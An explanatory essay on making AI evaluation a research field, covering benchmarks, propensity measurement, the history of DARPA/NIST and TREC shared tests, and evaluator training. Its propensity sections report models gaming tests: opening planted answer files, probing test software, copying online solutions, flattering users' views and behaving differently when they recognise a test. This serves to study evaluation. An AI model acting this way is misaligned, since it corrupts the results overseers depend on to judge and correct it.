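# Building a research field for AI evaluation: training, shared tools and common rules for measuring model behaviour

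## What is AI evaluation research, and what would building a field of it involve?

AI evaluation research uses structured tests, called evaluations or "evals", to study what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies and governments rely in part on the results when making decisions about releasing a model. Building a research field means deliberately training people and creating the tools, institutions and shared rules the research needs. AI evaluation already has some of each, and most of the disagreement is about how far they fall short of a working science.

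### One evaluation from start to finish

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can solve well-posed research problems in theoretical physics without human hints. An agent here is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets the model search the web, write code and run it.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 tasks from specialists, whom they asked for problems close to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed a parameter. One problem starts from a published black-hole calculation in five-dimensional spacetime and requires the result in four dimensions. Solving it took an author of the original paper about a day. A fixed set of tasks like this with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Keeping the answers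 unpublished guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. This protection was imperfect because some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

The next step is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other work used to get a model to show what it can do. Each agent ran in an ordinary consumer harness (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code) at the highest reasoning setting available, with no cap on cost and a limit of eight hours for most problems. Each agent ran through the test twice, once with web search and once without. The runs used Harbor, an evaluation framework (software that runs tests on a model, scores the answers and keeps the logs). Elicitation matters because a failure can come from the set-up. Opus 5.5 solved one problem with web search off, but with web search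 on it gave no valid answer because it kept hitting a limit on output length.

The scorer is the part of a test that turns a model's output into a mark. Physicists can write one formula in many equivalent ways, and using a second language model as judge would have added its own errors, so Chandra and colleagues substituted values for the variables and compared the resulting numbers. There were still problems with the scoring. Two prompts didn't specify a convention, so the answer key had to allow for the choices the agents made. The first round of marking also counted several of Astra's answers as wrong, but when the specialists checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and concluded that Astra's answers were correct.

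With web search, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Opus 5.5 solved 46, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. These figures come from a single run, and the same agent can answer differently when run again. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two agents were equally good and a coin flip decided which of them solved each of those three, the same agent would get all three one time in four, so the order of the top two is weakly supported. The gap between Astra and GLM is far too wide to be explained by luck. Readers can only do the coin-flip calculation if they have item-level results, which record how a model did on each question.

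The last step is to draw a claim from the score. Chandra and colleagues were careful to conclude only that the best agents can carry out concrete calculations across theoretical physics, not that they can do physics research unaided, because the test does not cover the earlier steps of choosing a good question and turning it into a calculation. This concern is called construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability or tendency it claims to measure. The benchmark is also close to saturation, the point at which top models score so high that it no longer tells them apart, although it still separates the weaker ones.

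### Capability and propensity

The physics test measures a capability, which is what a model can do when given a task. A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that the two need different mathematics.

Their starting point is a standard formula from the theory of human testing:

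P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt, so each question gets a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

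The result is a hill-shaped curve, and A scales its peak to 1. Suppose a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A model that takes too much risk picks the $500 option and one that takes too little picks the certain $10, so both earn less on average than a model in between. If U goes to infinity, the second curve flattens to 1 and the formula becomes the capability formula again, which makes a capability the special case in which more is never too much.

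Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated models' propensities on one benchmark and found that these predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The evidence is early. The researchers deliberately pushed the models towards each trait before measuring it, and one of their four traits was a preference for red over blue. How well the method works for a trait like deceit is an open question. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, written by a team that included psychologists and specialists in psychological testing, adds scoring guides and test items for further traits, but it appeared only in October 2026.

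Most propensity tests in use are simpler. They put a model in a situation and count what it does. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hard assignments along with a chance to cheat. In one, the agent competes in a tournament to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the true coordinates, and the agent is counted as cheating only if it opens that second file. The overall score is an average over ten task categories. Nine measure how often a model attempts to cheat, and the tenth measures how far it shifts its estimates towards the user's views. GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well at physics, scored about 47%, with category results ranging from 0% on software repair to 100% on tedious arithmetic. Opus 5.5 scored 11% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 78%.

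Phan and colleagues conclude from a low score only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. When they moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate (excluding the category on bending to the user's views) rose from 42% to 97%. In a chess task, rewording one sentence of the prompt sharply reduced cheating.

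A second test gives very different rates. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker with its own measure of "reward hacking", which means getting a good result by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Its announcement lists GPT-6 Astra among five models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate at 0.8%. The announcement may not have distinguished carefully between versions, but that would hardly explain a gap between 47% and less than 10%. The two groups gave models different opportunities to cheat and defined cheating differently. Still, Opus 5.5 does well on both tests, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do badly on both. For now, the ranking of models across such tests is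 probably more reliable than any one percentage.

Propensities can also distort capability scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who looked only at final answers could mistake cheating for skill, so AISI staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, caught GPT-5 submitting an answer it had found in an online write-up of a hacking challenge.

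Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator, Apollo Research, judged its own results unreliable as evidence of the model's alignment. But in CheatBench, agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others.

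### Who does the work

Developers test their own models and keep much of the data private. They also bring in third-party evaluators, which are people or groups that test models they didn't develop. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards, to supplement its in-house tests. The benchmarks included one from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, and a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk.

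Government institutes such as AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, which is part of NIST, form another group. Academics wrote the physics benchmark and the propensity formula. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, produced CheatBench. Gray Swan, a company, evaluates models privately for AI developers and funds its own public tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party assessments as applying a fraction of the rigour and effort of AI developers' most sophisticated internal teams.

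### Four jobs

Building a field out of these scattered efforts comes down to four jobs.

One part of building the field is training evaluators, who need to know the subject of the test and also how models fail, cheat and respond to prompts. The physics benchmark needed specialists across eleven areas as well as people who could run agents and read their logs.

Building a field also involves building shared tools. Chandra and colleagues used Harbor, a framework already in use for another benchmark, rather than writing their own, and CheatBench's general harness came from the same project. Without shared software, each team would have to build its own version, and differences between the versions would affect the scores.

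The field also has to agree on tests. Because it has not, a buyer or regulator who wants to know how often GPT-6 Astra cheats has two figures to choose from, and the higher is nearly five times the lower, possibly more.

The remaining task is to agree on how to report results. Readers can learn little from Muse Spark's cheating rate unless they know which harness produced it. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said there are no standards for what a report should include.

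Training, shared tools and common rules depend on each other. Two laboratories can use the same test and still publish scores that nobody can compare, if they report different details about how they ran it.

### What a mature field would look like

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024) makes the best-known case for doing this work deliberately. It argues that companies' safety policies already depend on evaluation results, and that future laws may tie risk thresholds to particular tests. A result that blocks a release could cost a company a great deal of money, and the company may challenge it in court. Evaluations therefore have to withstand hostile scrutiny, and Apollo judged that those of the time could not.

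The main evidence was that trivial choices changed the results. One study that Apollo cited had found that small changes in prompt formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported shifts of about five points from changes such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A). Google's Gemini Ultra had just beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with a new prompting technique, but GPT-4 still scored higher with an older one. If the ranking depends on the prompt, evaluators may fail to find a dangerous ability only because nobody has tried the right prompt yet.

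Apollo described three stages, modelled on the history of aviation. In a nascent field there are few or no agreed practices, and researchers spend their effort on exploring methods and defining terms. In a maturing field, academics, companies, auditors and policymakers informally agree on norms, though not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. A mature field has formal standards, statistical estimates of confidence and settled consequences for a given result. It should be able to answer six questions:

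- What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do researchers agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Do the results hold up under different conditions?
- Does a rerun give the same result?
- Can the evaluator offer a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
- How well do results on current systems predict future ones?

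This view dates from early 2024, and its examples come from models that answered multiple-choice questions. The complaint is less dated than the examples, because a change of harness or one sentence in a chess prompt can now alter results as a change of brackets did then. The six questions are also still useful for judging evaluations. The physics benchmark does well on the first. Its coverage is less even, because the organisers recruited experts they knew. It also rests on one run and guarantees nothing outside its 50 problems. CheatBench varies the conditions and finds that the results often do not hold.

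The field seems to be between the first two stages. The Singapore Consensus describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous but greatly varying in rigour. NPR reports that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a common standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which they work, the sort of informal agreement Apollo associated with a maturing field. No law yet requires third-party evaluation, though. Capability testing looks to be early in the maturing stage, while propensity testing, whose instruments are only now becoming available, looks nascent.

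Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a broader case in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They say a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalise beyond the experiment, and a habit of refining both over time. They contrast this with producing benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months. They draw three lessons from older safety fields: measures must track real-world performance, researchers must keep revising those measures, and institutions and shared norms need funding.

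Apollo mostly wanted more trustworthy results from tests run before release, while Weidinger and colleagues doubt that such tests can be enough without evidence from actual use. For example, AI-written code may run correctly, but users may misunderstand and misapply it. Repeating a test of whether the code runs would not reveal this problem. Monitoring after release could, and researchers could then add a test of whether people can read the code. They report that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people and AI interact. If they are right, a field could meet much of Apollo's standard for maturity, including formal rules and narrow error bars, and still measure the wrong things.

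The community that would have to do this work is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR in late 2026 that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* likewise calls the field growing but still young. Freedman has a stake in the subject, since Fathom has pushed for laws that would give independent verifiers a formal role. But his estimate fits with *Frontier AI Auditing*, which in January 2026 counted only a small number of specialised private evaluators and government agencies. Because the estimate counts organisations, it probably misses people like the university physicists behind TheoPhysEval, who built an evaluation alongside their other research.

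## How did shared tests turn speech recognition and text search into research communities?

Research on speech recognition and text search once had the problem AI evaluation has now. Each group tested its own systems in its own way, so nobody could tell whose worked best. Both fields largely solved this in the late 1980s and 1990s with help from the same two US agencies: DARPA, which funds research for the Defense Department, and NIST, which ran the tests.

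### The funding winter

In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, chaired a committee that reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. Pierce was influential because he had supervised the team that built the first transistor. The committee had a low opinion of computer translations and diplomatically suggested that any money should go to realistic and fairly short-range goals. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, recounts that funders understood the implied criticism, and that US funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than twenty years.

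In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, Pierce compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with the appeal of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He also made a more useful complaint about the field's methods. He called the typical researcher's work "an experience, not an experiment", because the researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or fails in some obscure way, and nobody learns anything definite from it.

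DARPA tried again from 1972 to 1975, with a project that applied the rule-based AI of the time to understanding speech. Observers judged it a failure, and DARPA ended its funding. Liberman says that neither speech recognition nor machine translation then received any US research funding until 1986. He attributes this gap to Pierce's two attacks, but DARPA started its speech project after both of them, so the project's failure probably contributed too.

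Funders in the 1980s had little evidence for judging AI research. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA managed its AI grants in that decade, quoting a history the agency commissioned. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and researchers kept to a code of silence about each other's failures. Managers therefore judged progress partly by how nervous the speakers looked. A group with a good method had no way to prove it to a sceptical official.

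### The common task method

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, whom the National Security Agency had lent to DARPA, designed a speech programme that addressed Pierce's complaints. NIST would score every system on the same data with the same measure, to guard against hype. Participants had to explain their methods to DARPA and to each other when the results came out, to make sure that people learned something. Organising research around one shared task, shared data and a score computed by a neutral body became known as the common task method. Koch and Peterson describe much the same design, but credit the idea to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, and say that Wayne ran the first contest in 1987.

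The organisers of a project first wrote a detailed task definition and evaluation plan in consultation with researchers, then published both. NIST also published its scoring software at the start. Participants received one set of data for building their systems and another for practice tests. NIST kept back a third set for periodic public evaluations.

The standard score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

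word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "show me flights to Boston" and the system writes "show me a flight to Austin". It has inserted "a" and got two other words wrong. That is three errors on five spoken words, an error rate of 60%.

Only two teams entered the first contest. Carnegie Mellon University's system used hand-written rules, while the company BBN's used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words most probably produced a given series of sounds. BBN won, but so narrowly that it could have been luck. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach clearly beat the rules. These two rounds of testing did more to settle the dispute than years of argument had. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously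 dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

### Why it worked

Many people disliked the plan. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce said that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained that being told what to do and then tested repeatedly was like being back in first grade. Liberman gives three reasons why the plan succeeded anyway.

Shared tests most obviously helped these fields by attracting money. Officials could defend a programme whose results they could check, and could keep it going when error rates fell. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further and say that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

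Liberman's second reason is that the method changed daily work. Because the scoring was automatic and the software public, a researcher could change one thing, rerun the practice test and keep the change if the error rate fell. People who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Such frequent testing made the withheld data important, because a team that tunes its system hundreds of times against the same practice recordings may only be fitting it to the quirks of those recordings, and a test on new ones will show this.

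The third reason is the most relevant to field-building. Researchers who worked on the same data with the same measure could understand and reuse each other's results. This became valuable enough that many groups took part without any DARPA funding, which is fairly strong evidence of a real community. In a later talk, *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) argues that people have underrated the growth of large research communities across organisations and countries.

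Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal measure. In 2010, all 274 presentations at the field's main conference used published data and published evaluation methods. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were still unusual in papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm a decade later.

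The method's contribution to technical progress is harder to judge. Liberman and Wayne themselves also credit ambitious numerical targets, strong multiyear funding, growing datasets and rapidly increasing computing power, according to a summary of their later article by AAAI, the main American association for AI research. These all arrived together, and there was no comparison group that had the money and computers but no shared test. A shared test also didn't guarantee progress, as error rates on one standard set of telephone conversations were stuck at 20–30% around 2000. Liberman has a stake in the story, since he works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of the shared datasets. There is a strong case that the method restarted funding and made results comparable. It plausibly made the systems better too, but nobody can quantify how much.

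### TREC and the problem of judging a million documents

Text search had shared tests much earlier. In the 1960s, the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues at Cranfield, in England, built a test collection, which consisted of 1,400 documents, 225 requests for information and a record of which documents were relevant to each request. Other collections followed, but according to Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, none held more than about 10,000 documents, because obtaining and labelling them cost too much for any one group. Commercial search companies doubted that techniques tested on such small collections would work on their own much larger ones.

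In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a collection of around a million documents. NIST also proposed an open workshop using it, and the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992. According to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, 25 organisations tested their systems in the first year, and more than 300 had taken part by 2016.

A collection this large creates a problem that speech recognition does not have, because finding every relevant document means reading the whole collection, whereas a transcriber only has to write down what a speaker said. *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007) gives the usual size as 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, which at the upper end makes 50 million judgements. At half a minute each, they would take one person about two hundred years of full-time work. Judging a random sample wouldn't help, because relevant documents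 are so rare that a sample of reasonable size would contain almost none.

TREC's solution is called pooling. Each participating system ranks the documents for a topic, and the judges read only the top of each list, usually the first 100 documents. Documents outside this pool count as not relevant. With 40 systems, the judges would read at most 4,000 documents per topic, and fewer in practice because the lists overlap.

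Suppose systems A and B search a collection of 1,000 documents, and the judges pool the top four results from each. A returns documents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B returns 2, 5, 1 and 6, so the pool contains six documents. The judges find 1, 2 and 5 relevant, which means A found two relevant documents in its top four and B found three.

Later, another group tests system C on the same collection. C works differently and returns documents 1, 7, 8 and 5. Documents 7 and 8 are relevant, but no judge has read them, so they count as irrelevant.

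| System | Top four documents | Relevant, by the pool's judgements | Relevant, if judges had read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 2, 5, 1, 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C (not in the pool) | 1, 7, 8, 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

C is the best system, but it ties for last. The pool also overstates the share of relevant documents that the other systems found. B appears to have found all three relevant documents, but there are at least five.

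Real pools are much deeper and draw on many more systems, so a new system's best documents have usually appeared in another system's list already. Voorhees reports that researchers have tested the method's conclusions against TREC's archive of past results and found them sound. She also reports that the method stops producing reusable collections when the document set is too large, as with the newest sets, which contained millions of web pages. The risk is greatest for a system that finds documents all the others miss, which may be the most interesting kind of system.

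Reusable collections let anyone score a new system without hiring judges. But scores from different years are not comparable, because each year's collection is different. The developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, solved this by keeping copies of the versions they had entered in each of the first eight TRECs and running every version on every collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. SMART was only one system, but its results had tracked those of the other participants each year, so Voorhees treats it as representative of the field.

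TREC may be a closer model for AI evaluation than the speech contests. The speech programme mainly built a community of people who made systems, while NIST measured the systems' performance. TREC's participants also debated measurement methods at each workshop and proposed new tasks, or "tracks", whose first run often served to define the problem. Researchers used the archive to study how many topics a fair comparison needs and how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. Apollo Research wants a science of evals to answer questions like these.

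### What was TREC worth?

TREC is also a rare case in which someone has tried to estimate the dollar value of building a research community around measurement. NIST hired the research institute RTI International to conduct the study. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated that each dollar spent on TREC between 1991 and 2009 brought search researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. NIST quotes this as $3 to $5.

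The estimate rests on a survey. Rowe and colleagues first meant to ask researchers how much more they would have spent without TREC, but in early interviews people found this hard to answer. Some said they would have done different research altogether. The survey therefore used a bidding game, in which respondents said whether TREC had been worth at least a certain sum to their organisation. A yes led to a higher sum and a no to a lower one, until the answer changed. The formula for the sum was:

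Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the fee for joining a data consortium ($200,000 for a company, $20,000 for a university). N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, R the share of them whose work the respondent knows, V the yearly cost of employing one (about $146,000), and X the number of years the organisation has used TREC's resources. P starts at 50% and changes with the respondent's answers. For a company with ten years of use and ten researchers whose work the respondent knows, the first question is whether TREC contributed at least $9.3 million. A yes raises P to 70% and the sum to $12.2 million, while a no lowers them to 25% and $5.7 million.

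A respondent with no clear idea of the value may well give an answer near the first number on the screen. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this "starting point bias" and say they could not control for it. They chose the method partly because the alternatives need larger samples.

Their analysis used answers from 93 people at US organisations. The survey went out through the mailing lists of TREC and the main professional group for search research. All but two respondents said they had used TREC's test collections, and Rowe and colleagues concede that the sample was somewhat biased. The reported benefits came to $105 million in 2009 prices. Scaling up to include organisations that had not answered, in proportion to their research spending, raised the total to $153 million. The costs came to about $30 million. The benefit-to-cost ratios of 3.35 and 5.07 come from these figures after discounting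 at 7% a year, which gives later benefits and costs less weight.

About 86% of the reported value came from companies, where only 28 of the respondents worked, so a few generous or cautious answers could have changed the total a lot. The costs include conference fees and travel but not the time researchers spent taking part. The benefits exclude gains to ordinary search engine users, which could make the estimate far too low.

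Rowe and colleagues' biggest assumption is that, without TREC, nothing like it would have existed at any point in the period they studied, although they say another government agency might eventually have started something similar. If an agency had done so in 1997, and done the job equally well, only the benefits up to 1996 would be attributable to TREC. By the study's own yearly figures, before discounting, these were about $13 million in reported benefits against $7 million in costs. That is a little under $2 for each dollar spent, about half the return under the original assumption.

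The study's best-known claim, that TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, is weaker. It comes from two survey questions. On average, respondents estimated that a 2009 search engine would find what a user wanted in about half the time a 1999 one took, and that 32% of this improvement was due to TREC. From these estimates, Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC, US internet users would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. They call the underlying percentages highly subjective and leave them out of the dollar figures. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, praised TREC for reviving search research but told them that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when its collections became smaller than those that search companies used. His account implies that TREC's influence was reduced for most of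 the decade the claim covers.

A single traceable case may be better evidence of TREC's influence than the 32%. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques and found a formula that a retired colleague, William Cooper, had published at TREC. Brewer built the Inktomi search engine on it. Of the academics surveyed, two-thirds believed that TREC had led more students to take graduate degrees in the subject, and 84% thought that attending as a student helped people find jobs. The respondents liked TREC enough to answer a long survey about it, and the study did not check their opinions against enrolment or hiring records.

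TREC was probably worth more to researchers than it cost. The exact ratio of benefits to costs is very uncertain, and the claim about web search is even more uncertain.

### What the scores left out

Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, had worked on test collections since the 1970s. Her *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) credits the DARPA evaluations with improving the technology, but argues that they measured systems in isolation from their users.

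One of her examples concerns a user who wants to read about modern laser printing. One system ranks a document about lasers fifth and a document about printing tenth, and each contains much the same relevant paragraph. A second system swaps the two documents. After ten results the two systems have the same score, which counts each document as if the user had read nothing before it. But by the tenth result the user has already read the other document and may now want something else, and what they want may depend on which document they saw first.

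The word error rate has a similar weakness. In the flight example above, writing "Austin" for "Boston" and adding an extra "a" each count as one error, although the first could send the caller to the wrong city and the second does no harm. If the booking system asks the caller to confirm the city, even the serious mistake wastes only a few seconds. Spärck Jones points out that researchers assumed better transcription would improve the whole system, and seldom asked how good the transcription needed to be for a given use.

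She thought that concentrating on the core score had created a "vicious evaluation circle", in which teams pursued ever smaller percentage gains. She estimated that the share of relevant documents in search results had levelled off at 30–40% in ordinary conditions, and that even laborious manual work on the queries could raise it only to about 50%. Because there was so little left to gain there, she wanted researchers to study what people were trying to do when they searched, though she accepted that this would be much harder to evaluate.

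TREC had an interactive track, though Spärck Jones objected that even this excluded real-world factors such as the design of the display. The RTI survey suggests that the track never became central, since only 26% of the researchers who had used its resources called them very important to their work, compared with 77% for the standard search task. Perhaps the track was badly designed, or perhaps researchers preferred a task they could score easily and often. If the second explanation is right, the hourly self-testing that made the common task method so productive also drew people away from questions that no program could score. Weidinger and colleagues complain that few evaluations of generative AI look at how people use it, and Spärck Jones made much the same complaint in 2001.

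### Did benchmarks create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson make the broader criticism that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people from government, universities and industry, read archives, and analysed 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018.

In Koch and Peterson's argument, peer reviewers weigh several qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and whether anyone can explain why a method works, while a benchmark usually measures only accuracy. When researchers must beat the best score to publish, their safest career move is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and larger networks with more data kept winning. Koch and Peterson tracked keywords for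 five families of methods and found that the number of papers on neural networks began to rise sharply in 2013, while the number on the other methods stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing fast. They argue that the field gained accuracy but lost explainability and efficiency in its use of data and energy, and that power moved to the few companies that could afford the computers.

They write that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up setting their own agenda, and largely because they gave it up. The abstract of a later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes both "breakneck progress" and the discouragement of alternatives. They think it is impossible to say whether such a monoculture is better or worse than ordinary basic science at producing knowledge.

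Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. Benchmarks spread through the field from 1987, and for the next 25 years several families of methods took turns leading it. The field narrowed only when one family could make much better use of large datasets and graphics chips, and companies had the money to supply both. Koch and Peterson accept this and attribute the narrowing to a combination of causes. We would also expect the same narrowing if neural networks were simply the better method. Counts of papers cannot show whether researchers dropped the alternatives too early.

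Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe good ideas that were slow to be adopted. Researchers had proposed a neural approach to machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated the benchmarks until neural ones caught up around 2014. Neural networks in general lost ground around 2000 to support vector machines, a rival method that scored better at the time. A new idea can look worse than it is when compared with methods that have been tuned for years, like system C in the pooling example. But Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that neural translation did eventually succeed on benchmarks, and that it first needed better computers and more data. More support in 1997 might have brought it forward by years or by very little.

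Another of their arguments matters more for AI evaluation. In speech recognition, the right answer is what the speaker said. Whether a system is safe or aligned depends on criteria that people have to work out and agree on, so a method that worked for speech recognition may not work for safety or alignment. This already seems to be a practical difficulty, since the two tests of cheating gave GPT-6 Astra very different rates, partly because their makers defined cheating differently.

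Text search is in between, since people can disagree about whether a document is relevant. Researchers rescored the archived TREC results after changing which documents counted as relevant, and checked whether the comparisons between systems still held. AI evaluators could similarly score one set of agent transcripts under both definitions of cheating. If the models ranked in the same order each time, the disagreement would matter less than it seems to, at least for comparing models.

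## How are evaluation researchers trained, and what is known about whether it works?

Scoring one set of agent transcripts under two definitions of cheating would be a good project for someone new to AI evaluation, because it uses most of the skills the job requires. The trainee would write code to apply each definition and read enough transcripts to check that the code labels them correctly. Telling a legitimate method from a shortcut requires subject knowledge, and deciding whether a change in the agents' ranking is due to chance requires statistics. Designing a new test would also require experimental design, such as working out whether agents cheat because they are inclined to or because the prompt was ambiguous.

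### What people learn from courses and what they learn on the job

Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals*, which Apollo shared with hackathon participants in November 2023, gives most space to getting a language model to do specific things by prompting it, training it further or building software around it. It also recommends software engineering, experimental design and a habit of looking for other explanations of a result. It covers statistics and subject knowledge only briefly and does not cover reading transcripts. Evaluators probably needed these skills less in 2023, when many tests consisted of short questions and answers.

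Courses are best suited to written knowledge that changes slowly, such as statistics, the theory of testing, the principles of experimental design and basic programming. Subject knowledge usually comes from an earlier career. TheoPhysEval, for example, drew on its creators' background in physics.

The rest is harder to teach in a classroom. Apollo's staff say that evaluators need a feel for how a model will react to different prompts. They developed theirs through hours of trying things out, and often struggled to explain it or pass it on to less experienced colleagues. Apollo also says that people learn scientific judgement by doing research with a more experienced supervisor. Newcomers can start alone by reproducing or extending existing work. Reading transcripts is probably also easier to learn through practice than in a classroom, since a beginner can compare their marks with an experienced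 reader's and discuss the differences.

### Four routes into the work

| Route | Length | Selection | Teaching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught course (International Programme on AI Evaluation) | 150 hours over four months | 40 places, over 600 applicants | Lectures, exercises, a week in person | Diploma and a project |
| Bootcamp (ARENA) | 4–5 weeks, full time | About 30 places | Coding exercises | Working code and a short project |
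| Mentored fellowship (MATS) | 10–12 weeks, full time | 126 offers, 2,203 applicants | Research under a mentor | A research project, often a paper |
| Contributing tests | Varies | Light or none | Workshops and comments on the work | A test that others can run |

ARENA trains engineers for AI safety research. Its organisers added evaluation to the curriculum because the number of jobs in the area was growing and they saw many ways for beginners to produce misleading results. Students design a test, generate questions with a language model, run them in Inspect (AISI's evaluation framework) and build a simple agent. A month-long bootcamp is good for learning to use the tools, but it leaves students little time to find out that their own experiments were badly designed.

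MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, gives that kind of experience. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing and a mentor from an organisation such as METR, Apollo, AISI or one of the main AI companies. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a term of ten weeks instead of twelve, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. Evaluation is one of several subjects fellows can work on.

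MATS has documented its admissions process unusually well. Language models screen the applications and grade them for research skill, technical skill and soft skills. The best applicants go on to the mentors, who rank the people they want. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that different groups of mentors favoured different qualities. Those working on capability evaluations gave roughly even weight to the research and technical scores but were less likely to pick applicants with high marks for soft skills, other things being equal. This finding comes from one cohort and may be due to chance.

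People can also learn by writing tests for others to use. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised a research sprint in London to support an AISI bounty programme. Participants attended workshops by AISI and Apollo staff, competed for £3,400 in prizes, and designed tasks for testing advanced models before release. This route is cheap and produces useful tests, but how much contributors learn depends on how carefully someone reviews their work.

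### The International Programme on AI Evaluation

The most deliberate attempt to make evaluation an academic subject is a course that ran from February to May 2026. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network in Valencia, sponsored the course, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded it. ValgrAI's *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* says AI safety institutes and leading laboratories are short of evaluation experts, and describes the course as a foundation for the first master's degree in the field.

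Of the 150 hours, 90 were online, 20 were hands-on classes and 40 were in a final week in Valencia. All 40 participants had full scholarships. The diploma carries 15 credits in ECTS, the system European universities use to recognise each other's courses. That is a quarter of a full-time year and normally means at least 375 hours of work, so students were expected to do more than half of the work outside the timetable.

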